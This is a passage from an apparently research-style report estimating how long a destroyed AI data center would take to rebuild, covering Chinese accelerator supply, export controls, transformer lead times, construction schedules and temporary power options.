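Chinese companies already face a milder version of the shortage that losing Taiwan would cause, because US export controls bar them from buying most of the accelerators that TSMC makes. A Chinese company that lost a large cluster could buy Chinese-made accelerators, import the Nvidia models that are permitted, buy smuggled ones, or rent machines in data centers abroad. Huawei produces about as much computing power in five weeks as one of China's largest known AI sites holds. But much of Huawei's 2026 output relies on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, producing enough to replace that site would take about eight months.

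### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Analysts convert an accelerator into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion a second. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion a second, so it counts as half an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit rates instead and counts it as 0.76 of an H100.

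This measure suits training better than serving customers. When a chatbot writes an answer, the accelerator has to read much of the model from memory for each new word, and its processor often sits idle until the data arrives. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data can be read from memory, is a better guide for this work. The table gives both measures, from published specifications.

| Accelerator | Computing (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
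|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US controls, has the widest gap between the two measures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may serve customers better than an H100, even though it counts as less than a sixth of one. The number of replacements needed therefore depends on what the destroyed cluster was used for. On paper, an owner would need two 950DTs to replace each H100 used for training, but fewer than one for each H100 used for memory-bound work.

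Neither measure accounts for software. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. An owner who replaces a destroyed Nvidia cluster with Ascends could reload the checkpoint but would have to adapt the training code, and the new machines might then run well below their rated speed.

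### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Huawei designs most of China's accelerators. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarize Epoch AI's study of the company's plans. The full study estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of the study's ranges. (Nvidia's figure also suggests that the reference site's share of world output, put at 15% of a quarter, is if anything too high.)

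Epoch AI reached 1.5 million by adding up the memory that Huawei could get. The last column is each number of units multiplied by the conversion factor above, so its total differs slightly from 880,000.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
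| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's 910Cs, which depend on that stockpile and on smuggled HBM, provide more than a third of the company's computing this year. The 950PR avoids the shortage, but Huawei designed it for reading users' prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than training, so it would be a poor replacement for an accelerator in a training cluster.

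China's main memory maker, CXMT, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, according to SemiAnalysis forecasts that Epoch AI uses. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone. That is roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year, or about 3% measured by memory bandwidth.

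The processors are a less immediate limit. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, so it repeats steps on older machines. This slows production and creates more chances for error. SMIC's process fits about half as many transistors per square millimeter as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest accelerators. Epoch AI expects a gap of about that size to last through 2030.

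Yield, the share of dies that work, also falls steeply as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimeters work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same density of defects. The same calculation gives yields of about 18% for dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimeters) and 35% for dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimeters). SMIC's real yields may be quite different, but the calculation shows why Huawei would choose smaller dies even if they made the accelerator slower.

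### Why production estimates differ

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip supply chains, estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about later shipments. SMIC had given Ascends a fairly small share of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense, but SemiAnalysis pointed out that this could change quickly.

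Shifting capacity would produce more processors, but Huawei would also need memory for them. Epoch AI expects each 950DT in 2026 to use four stacks of HBM, so another 500,000 would need 2 million stacks, about twice what Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to supply to Huawei this year. An optimist therefore has to assume that CXMT expands faster, that smugglers bring in much more HBM, or that Huawei sells more accelerators without it. The Council on Foreign Relations found that even in an aggressive case, with 2 million Huawei accelerators in 2026, they would provide only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power.

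Other estimates are much lower. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, according to the Hudson Institute. That is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, at 2.5 H100s per B300. Different assumptions about memory could explain the gap. Without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 500,000, and with only Chinese HBM it would be 120,000.

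Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 units is reasonable for planning a replacement in 2026, because the foreign memory is already in China and The Wall Street Journal reported a similar number. Assuming that output will keep rising at the same pace in 2027 would be risky, because growth in CXMT's production must first make up for the exhausted stockpile of foreign memory.

### Permitted imports and smuggled accelerators

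The US government began considering license applications for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that exporters have to show that a sale does not take supply from US customers, and that buyers must submit the accelerators for independent testing in the United States.

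Permission to apply does not guarantee delivery. ChinaTalk left H200s out of its count of Chinese computing power in spring 2026 because the orders were unconfirmed and seemed stuck with regulators. If Washington approved all 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025, they would add 700,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's annual output. A cautious estimate would exclude these chips until they arrive.

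Smuggling is harder to measure, and the estimates keep rising. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone is 312,000. ChinaTalk raised it by 30%, from 240,000, in response to news of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

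Trade records suggest that AI servers flowed into China faster in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap could exist because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is above the price of ordinary servers and consistent with that of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

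At $400,000 a server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. If each server held eight accelerators, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the total would be 550,000 H100-equivalents. This is a rough upper estimate for the trade they identified, since some of the servers may have been legal. They believe other routes carry even more.

A smuggled cluster would also be hard to restore. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service it, so the owner could not count on official spare parts or help with salvage. The owner would then have to compete for replacements in a tight market. Downing (2026) reported in November that a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market (*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

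### Renting abroad after the November 2026 rule

Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid many of these problems by renting accelerators in other countries, mainly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that they had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress gave the same central figure in October and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

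The delay in sending data between countries seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using this capacity for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. The accelerators in a run exchange most of their data within the cluster, and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly affect engineers in China who were starting and monitoring a run in Malaysia. Chinese limits on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

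On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that could close much of this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three main changes:

- Anyone supplying advanced accelerators for a data center needs a license if the data center provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- Exporters need a license to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned customers.
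- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to have accelerators made abroad through another company.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around shipment limits by renting in third countries. The rule already seems to be having an effect. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their accelerators. Downing reports that Nvidia was also requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese.

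Congress had not changed these rules by December 4, when Nanos and colleagues listed two pending bills. The Remote Access Security Act would put controls on renting into law, and the MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, which could slow SMIC and CXMT. Rhodium Group says in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) that Washington will most likely settle on a policy between strict enforcement and a deal with China, so an owner planning a recovery should not assume the current rules will last.

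### Dividing a lost cluster by annual supply

The table combines the sources. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic computing at about 80%, which implies roughly another 220,000 H100-equivalents from Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese designers. The smuggling figure lies between ChinaTalk's median for 2025 and the estimate from 2026 trade records.

| Source | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Plausible range |
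|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 | 155,000–1.4 million |
| Other Chinese designers | 220,000 | 40,000–350,000 |
| Smuggled accelerators | 400,000 | 180,000–570,000 |
| Permitted Nvidia imports | Uncertain | 0–700,000 |
| Rented abroad (existing capacity, not annual supply) | 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Chinese production and smuggling together add about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year. Forecasts from the Institute for Progress imply a somewhat higher rate. In October, the institute expected China's total to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by 2027. Of that growth, 2.4 million would be added inside China, presumably including some H200s, and the rest would be rented.

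Dividing the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, by that supply gives an estimate of how long its chips would take to replace. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's capacity from its cooling units, as Epoch AI does for US campuses. Blurred fan blades on the cooling towers and water vapor above them suggested which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the Ascend chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

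Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, but Cottier and Bye found just two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. DeepSeek plans a much larger 1-gigawatt data center in Inner Mongolia that would also use Huawei accelerators. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the existing stock of these chips could not fill it.

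The Horinger figures help estimate what a Chinese version of the reference site would hold. Horinger uses 170 megawatts of server power, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate:

770 megawatts ÷ 2.1 kilowatts = about 370,000 H100-equivalents

That is less than 40% of what Nvidia's GB200s would provide with the same power. The next table shows how long each source would take to replace the two sites if the owner got all of that source's output or a quarter of it.

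| Supply | Horinger: all output | Horinger: a quarter | 1-gigawatt site: all output | 1-gigawatt site: a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 8 months | 32 months | 37 months | 12 years |
| Huawei, all accelerators | 5 weeks | 4 months | 5 months | 20 months |
| All Chinese designers | 4 weeks | 4 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| Chinese designers and smuggling | 3 weeks | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |

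The reference site's owner would need about eight weeks to replace the site's accelerators if it received a quarter of the world's output. A Chinese owner receiving a quarter of Huawei's output would need ten times as long to replace those at a site with less than half the computing capacity.

These times exclude installation and assume that every accelerator suits the work. Excluding the 950PRs would cut Huawei's supply by more than two-fifths. But the Chinese government might claim more than a quarter of the supply for a site it considered vital. It would have to take accelerators from other Chinese companies, because there are few exports to redirect. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei had put off selling Ascends abroad.

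Diverting finished accelerators would save the five months that Epoch AI allows between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Cottier and Bye assume another four months between sale and use, though a buyer in a hurry could probably shorten that if the data halls were ready.

Replacement also depends on the cause of the loss. After an accidental fire, a Chinese company could still apply for H200s or try to rent machines. If the United States had sabotaged the cluster, as could happen under MAIM, it would be very unlikely to license replacements. An estimate for that case should count only Chinese production, some smuggling and accelerators already in the country.

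The "Chinese HBM only" row is a pessimistic case for 2026 but could become more relevant once the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone. The outlook improves again by 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If Huawei is making 1 million a year with Chinese memory by then, its entire output could replace the larger campus in under two months.

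### Power equipment and buildings in China

China has a clearer advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how the country's vast expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States. China also has about 60% of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, according to a widely repeated industry estimate. A Chinese owner would seldom need to import a transformer, and the government could ask factories to delay export orders.

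Reliable averages for Chinese transformer lead times are hard to find, so we infer them from how fast campuses open. *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Galaxy campus delivered its first 120 megawatts in a year, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives 12 months for 100 megawatts. Unless the developers ordered their transformers well before construction, the first units must have arrived within that year. This is consistent with the 4 to 12 months that Siemens Government Technologies gave for the work without a backlog. Six to twelve months seems a reasonable guess for an owner with government support, but the largest units could take longer because the same factories are supplying a huge expansion of China's grid.

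Chinese data centers don't always open quickly. At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running 20 months later, in June 2025, with only 42 megawatts of server power. Epoch AI says the campus's buildings have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. A similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days, or 18 months. Abilene and Colossus 2 opened much larger first stages in less time than Horinger, so the fastest American projects have been at least as quick as the Chinese ones.

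A shortage of accelerators may have slowed Huawei's work at Horinger. One building there was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but did not run at full capacity until May 2026. Huawei may have had no reason to install the missing towers while it lacked accelerators to cool. A late customer or a slow contractor could also explain the delay, so it is weak evidence that Huawei could have opened the building sooner.

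Ascends also need about 2.6 times as much electricity as GB200s for the same computing capacity, which offsets some of China's advantage in power. China has enough power to supply them, but a rebuilder still has to install more transformers and chillers and build more halls.

### Chips in China, power equipment in the United States

For a gigawatt site, recovery time depends mainly on accelerators in China and on power equipment in the United States. A Chinese owner with a quarter of the supply would need 12 to 20 months to replace its accelerators, while transformers might take less than a year. An American owner buying commercially would wait far longer for transformers than for accelerators.

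For a site the size of Horinger, the conclusion holds only if the halls survive. The owner could obtain and install new accelerators in perhaps eight months, but new buildings would take 18 months or more. If the halls were destroyed, the reopening date would depend on construction time in China too, unless the owner found another hall with enough power and cooling.

China's factories lack the memory to make many more accelerators, however much the government is willing to pay, so a Chinese owner has little way to shorten the wait for replacements. An American owner's longest wait is for transformers, and finding spares or getting to the front of the queue can sometimes shorten it. The shortage in China would be far worse if several large clusters were lost together. Replacing three one-gigawatt sites would take Huawei's entire output for 15 months at its 2026 rate.

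## Putting the lead times into one recovery schedule

Large transformers usually take longest to replace at an American gigawatt site, but the reopening date also depends on what else the site lost. If the reference site lost everything, it would fully reopen after about 31 months based on middle estimates, with a range of 14 months to more than four years.

### Calculating the recovery time

Once crews have cleared the site, the critical path sets the reopening date. The recovery time, *R*, is therefore:

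*R* = *A* + max(*C*₁, *C*₂, …) + *K*

*A* is the time to assess the damage and clear the wreckage. Each *C* is the time remaining on one of the parallel chains of work when clearing ends. *K* is any commissioning time that the longest chain does not already include.

If an owner orders transformers on the first day, part of the lead time has passed by the time clearing ends. With a 29-month lead time and 3 months of clearing, *C* for the transformers is 26 months.

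*K* depends on which chain finishes last. If the buildings finish last, *K* is zero, because Epoch AI's 150 days from roof to operation already include racks and networking. If the transformers finish last, *K* is the number of weeks needed to install them and restart the halls. When two chains finish close together, it is safest to calculate when each would allow the site to start operating and use the later date.

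### Counting partial restarts

A site that reopens in stages loses less work than one that stays dark until the end. To count this, let *c*(*t*) be the share of the old capacity that is working *t* months after the loss. The setback is the missing share, added up over time:

*S* = ∫ [1 − *c*(*t*)] d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *R*

The unit is the cluster-month, the work the lost cluster would have done in one month. If nothing works until the whole site reopens, *S* equals *R*. If the owner has a constant share *f* of the lost capacity available elsewhere, *S* is (1 − *f*) × *R*, as in the earlier formula. Any training lost since the last checkpoint is additional to *S*.

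Colossus 2 provides real stages for the integral. The table uses Epoch AI's dates and assumes the reference site, with its 770 megawatts of servers, is restored at the same pace.

| Period | Days | Server power working | Share missing | Cluster-months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 to October 19, 2025 | 233 | 0 | 100% | 7.7 |
| October 19, 2025 to April 6, 2026 | 169 | 239 MW | 69% | 3.8 |
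| April 6 to June 15, 2026 | 70 | 490 MW | 36% | 0.8 |
| Total | 472 | | | 12.3 |

By June 15 Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, more than the reference site needs. The recovery would have taken 15.5 months, but the lost computing would have totaled 12.3 cluster-months, about a fifth less.

A rougher estimate can use the Carnegie Endowment's assumption that a data center takes 12 months to go from first operation to full capacity. If capacity rises steadily over that year, the setback is the time to first operation plus 6 cluster-months. Carnegie found that large US sites took an average of 13 months to reach first operation with on-site power and 25 months with grid power, which would give setbacks of 19 and 31 cluster-months. But these averages are for new sites, which had to obtain permits and connections that a rebuilder may still hold.

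The integral counts a small cluster's share of capacity in full, which overstates the recovery if the interrupted run needs all the accelerators at once. It also leaves out the growth in other sites' capacity during the wait, which matters more for a country than for one owner.

Energy researchers already value delay in a similar way. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, add the value of the computing that a site forgoes during construction to the cost of its electricity. Solar and battery systems that distribute direct current are rarely the cheapest option on energy cost alone. Once the forgone computing counts, they become the cheapest of the modeled options in 85% of US locations because they are quick to build. (With faster timelines for gas power, the figure is 55%.)

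### The reference site in three cases

The next table gives low, middle and high durations in months, assuming orders go out on the first day. The low transformer figure also assumes that the factory prioritizes the order and reuses an existing design. The table leaves out full backup generation because it can be added after reopening.

| Task | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
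| Assessing and clearing ruined halls | 2 | 3 | 6 | Rough guesses |
| Large transformers, to last delivery | 7 | 29 | 48 | Priority order; 2025 average; longest quotes |
| Switchgear and cooling plant | 7 | 9 | 18 | 2026 quotes |
| Installing transformers and restarting halls | 1 | 2 | 3 | Rough guesses |
| Building and fitting out halls | 12 | 23 | 30 | Abilene's first halls; 18-month shell plus 150 days; 24-month shell plus 6 months |
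| Accelerators | 4 | 6 | 14 | A quarter of world output; in the high case, made from scratch |

The high figure for assessment comes from the Gulf, where AWS took about six months to announce what it could not restore, as Haranas reported.

These durations give the following recovery times, in months until the whole site works again:

| What the site lost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
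| Power connection only | 8 | 31 | 51 |
| Halls and accelerators | 14 | 26 | 36 |
| Everything | 14 | 31 | 51 |

**If only the power connection is lost**, the owner waits 29 months for transformers and spends 2 more installing them and restarting the cluster. In the low case, the first of four transformers could be working after 4 months, and the others could follow at six-week intervals (the same invented rate as before). Each of the first three supplies 300 megawatts, so the owner loses only about 5.7 cluster-months of computing over the 8-month recovery. If crews can repair the old transformers, as they did at Metcalf, the outage could be closer to one month.

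**Halls and accelerators.** Clearing the site takes 3 months and building the halls takes 23, for a total of 26 months. The accelerators could arrive after 6 months, long before the halls are ready. The total is plausible because the gigawatt campuses that Epoch AI tracks took about 13 to 32 months from land clearing.

Abilene's 29 months may overstate the time for a campus planned at full size from the start. According to ENR's *Digging Deeper*, the builders could deliver each building in under a year, but the customer expanded the project from two buildings to eight after six months of work. The low case assumes all the reference site's halls are built at the same time, at the pace of Abilene's first halls.

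In the middle case, replacing the whole site takes no longer than replacing the power connection, because the owner can rebuild the halls while waiting for transformers. It might take a month or two longer if the new halls can't be tested until the transformers are running. Daou IDC, a data center company, writes on its blog that final integrated testing takes 10 to 14 weeks for a liquid-cooled AI hall, compared with 4 to 6 weeks for an air-cooled one.

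A simpler calculation checks the method. Wood Mackenzie's average lead time for a power transformer is 128 weeks, or about 29 months. An 18-month shell plus 150 days of fit-out takes about 23 months. If transformers were available immediately, recovery from a total loss would be about 6 months shorter, because the buildings would then determine the schedule. Including clearing and installation, as the table does, reduces the saving to 5 months (from 31 to 26).

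The same transformers would save about 20 months if the site had lost only its power connection. The owner would then wait 9 months for switchgear and could reopen after 11 months.

### A fast rebuild and a slow one

Even with the fastest plausible rebuild, the owner of a destroyed cluster loses about 14 cluster-months. This assumes that only one site is lost, crews clear it in 2 months, and manufacturers give the owner priority. At Abilene's early pace, all the halls would open together after 14 months. At Colossus 2's pace, the last stage would open after about 17.5 months, but earlier stages would open sooner, limiting the loss to 14.3 cluster-months.

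Temporary buildings might shorten the schedule. In 2025 Meta put accelerators in climate-controlled fabric structures while the concrete walls of a permanent building were still curing. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, shows the first structures eight weeks after land clearing began and ranks the project as the fastest of 138 to come online. SynMax left such projects out of its typical build times, partly because they are riskier to operate.

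But very fast plans often slip. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe a 50-megawatt project in New Jersey that the developer DataOne planned to deliver in 4 months. Late suppliers added 2 months. The shell went up quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work took far longer, and in mid-December 2025 the chillers for half the building were still not in place. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the project took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast. DataOne had not built a US data center before, so an experienced builder might do better.

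The slow rebuild assumes that several sites need the same equipment. Suppose three sites like the reference site each need four transformers, and factories can deliver one every six weeks. The twelfth would arrive about 15 months after the first. Even if the first arrived 3 to 8 months after the loss, the last site would not have full power until 19 to 24 months after the loss, compared with 8 to 13 months for a site rebuilt alone. A government could restore more capacity early by giving every site three transformers before giving any site a fourth, because the fourth adds only 100 megawatts.

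Without government priority, the wait could reach the 51 months in the table. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several major manufacturers have no free capacity on their main equipment lines for three to four years, and that suppliers quote three to five years for one small transformer component. A campus that must replace its own gas power plant could wait longer, since Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines.

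Even if ten sites were destroyed, accelerators would probably not determine the recovery date. If the owners shared a quarter of world output, they could replace the accelerators in about 22 months, well before the buildings would be ready in the slow case.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the recovery time, in months, changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

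| Input varied | Power connection only | Halls and accelerators | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 26 | 31 |
| Large transformers | 11–50 | 26 | 26–50 |
| Installing transformers and restarting halls | 30–32 | 26 | 30–32 |
| Assessing and clearing | 31 | 25–29 | 31 |
| Building and fitting out halls | 31 | 15–33 | 31–33 |
| Switchgear and cooling plant | 31 | 26 | 31 |
| Accelerators | 31 | 26 | 31 |

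Recovery time depends most on the wait for transformers if the site has lost its power connection, and on construction time if it hasn't. Faster delivery of accelerators wouldn't shorten recovery in any of the three cases. It would help if the halls and power both survived, in which case the owner could reopen in 4 to 14 months. It also matters in China, where replacing a gigawatt site's accelerators could take more than a year.

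Better construction data also changes the estimate in some cases but not others. SynMax found that the median build time for 2025 projects was five months shorter than older planning models assume. Taking five months off the middle figure would shorten the halls-and-accelerators case from 26 months to 21, but the total-loss case would stay at 31 months.

For a large cloud company that loses one site, 31 months is probably too pessimistic. If it can redirect transformers and switchgear from its next campus, buildings would become the bottleneck, and recovery would probably take 15 to 26 months.

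### Common errors in estimating

The simplest mistake is to add up the durations of tasks that run in parallel. The middle column of the task table adds up to 72 months, more than twice the correct recovery time after a total loss. The opposite mistake is to schedule tasks in parallel when they need the same crane, test crew or factory slot.

A less obvious error is to use average lead times when the site has to wait for the last item. Suppose the four transformers come from different factories, each with an average wait of 29 months and a standard deviation of 6 months (an invented figure). If the delays are independent, the last transformer arrives after about 35 months on average. If all four came from one factory, they would tend to be late together, and the average wait for the last one would be closer to 29 months.

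The same problem arises where chains of tasks meet, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls it merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives an example in which two tasks that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time have only a 36% chance of both doing so, and three such tasks have a 22% chance. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery depended on 57 converging tasks and was already five days behind, although managers had listed only one risk in their review.

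GAO recommends a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random duration for each task, calculates the finishing date and repeats this many times. For a total loss, suppose the power chain takes an average of 31 months with a standard deviation of 8, and the buildings take an average of 26 with a standard deviation of 4 (both deviations are invented). If the two are independent, the buildings finish last about 29% of the time, and the average recovery takes nearly 33 months, compared with 31 for the power chain alone. An owner should therefore keep tracking construction of the buildings even when the transformers are expected to take longer.

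Estimators also mistake delivery for operation. Epoch AI counts each building at OpenAI's planned campus in Shackelford County, Texas, as fully operational only six months after its listed completion date. *The full-stack data center orchestrator*, a report from the consultancy PwC (Satapathy, Cardamone and colleagues, 2026), explains that each manufacturer tests its own equipment but often nobody is responsible for testing the whole system. Owners then fail to budget for the time between accepting the building and getting useful work from the cluster. Lovely warns about contracts that define completion as a finished building instead of a powered, working one. A rebuilder could tie the final payment to a successful training test under full load.

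Finally, a schedule that lists every part may still omit the workers needed to install them. GAO's *A Process for Creating and Maintaining Reliable Schedules* calls for assigning resources, including labor, to every activity. Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) reports that shortages of skilled workers already threaten prominent data center projects.

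Suppose the reference site has seven halls that each need 5 months of fit-out, but only enough electricians and pipefitters for three at a time. If the power connection survived, three halls would open after 26 months, three more after 31 and the last after 36. The labor shortage adds 10 months to the full recovery but less than 4 cluster-months to the setback, because six of the seven halls are working after 31 months.

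## Restarting with temporary generation and mobile substations

If a site loses only its power connection, its accelerators could sit idle for 31 months on the middle estimate. Temporary power can shorten that wait. Generators on site can supply the halls at medium voltage, bypassing the destroyed large transformers. A mobile substation or borrowed transformer can replace the destroyed transformers, but only if the transmission line still works. Both options need equipment that already exists, because a new turbine can now take longer to arrive than a new transformer.

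### Units needed for 100 megawatts and 1 gigawatt

The table's sizes for turbines, engines and battery containers, and its delivery times for turbines and batteries, come from *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026). The other figures are rough estimates based on typical industry practice. The counts exclude spare units.

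| Option | Typical unit | Units for 100 MW | Units for 1 GW | Delivery | Main need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted gas turbines | 30 MW | 4 | 34 | 18–24 months if new, perhaps far longer | Gas pipeline, air permit |
| Gas engines | 5–18 MW | 6–20 | 56–200 | About 2 years if new | Gas pipeline, air permit |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | 330 | 3,300 | 3 months for a small order | Gas pipeline |
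| Batteries, to supply one day | 6 MWh | 400 | 4,000 | 9–15 months if new | Power to recharge them |
| Mobile substations | 50 MVA | 2 | 20 | Days to weeks on loan, a year or more if new | Working transmission line |
| Borrowed transformers | 300 MVA | 1 | 4 | Weeks, if one fits | Working transmission line |

**Gas turbines** are the only generators on the list that a company has installed at close to 1 gigawatt in under a year. Ghosh and colleagues note that crews can have one 30-megawatt Mitsubishi model ready a day after it reaches the site. Fuel is harder to arrange. Small turbines turn a little over a third of the energy in their gas into electricity, so generating 1 gigawatt would take about 210 million cubic feet of gas a day. A campus built for grid power may not have a pipeline that large. Trucks could bring liquefied gas, but it would take about 26 loads a day for every 100 megawatts,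 or about 260 for 1 gigawatt.

Fuel deliveries also limit diesel generation. If the site's backup generators survived, they could run part of it immediately, but generating 100 megawatts would burn about 19 tanker loads of diesel a day. That is manageable for a few weeks, but the full site would need 190 loads a day, which is too many to sustain even for that long.

**Gas engines** are smaller than turbines and respond faster. They can start in 30 seconds and go from idle to full power in under a minute, while a turbine changes its output by only 10% to 15% a minute. Ghosh and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example 6 turbines and 20 engines for 340 megawatts. The wait for gas engines is probably about the same as the two years Linesight gives for large backup generators, since several manufacturers make both.

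**Fuel cells** produce electricity from gas without burning it, which makes air permits easier to get. Bloom Energy, the main US supplier, promised Oracle in 2025 that it could power a data center within 90 days. It planned to have the capacity to make 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. The reference site would need half a year's output at that rate, and other customers have probably ordered much of that output. Fuel cells are therefore more realistic for the first 100 megawatts than for the whole site.

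The capacity of mobile substations is limited by what roads can carry. Most are rated at a few tens of megavolt-amperes, and the largest at around 100. Utilities keep them for use during repairs, and crews can often connect one within a day or two. Few work at 345 kilovolts or above, so a site on such a line might have to connect to a lower-voltage line nearby. Two or three mobile substations could plausibly restart one hall, but 20 would need 20 separate connections, and no utility is likely to have that many substations to lend.

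A few **borrowed transformers** can restore power to the whole site. Each also needs a high-voltage breaker. Ghosh and colleagues give a lead time of 12 to 57 months for a new breaker, so the owner should try to borrow one with each transformer.

An AI company with several campuses could move transformers from its working campuses to the damaged one. If four other gigawatt campuses each had four 300-megavolt-ampere transformers, taking one from each would leave those campuses with about 900 megawatts each and give the damaged site enough capacity to run at full power. The company would lose 400 megawatts elsewhere to regain 1,000, but no campus would have enough spare capacity to cover another transformer failure.

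### Why training also needs batteries

Accelerators in a training run compute together, then pause to exchange results, often repeating this cycle every few seconds. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on 50,000 accelerators that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while exchanging results, and switch between the two levels in milliseconds.

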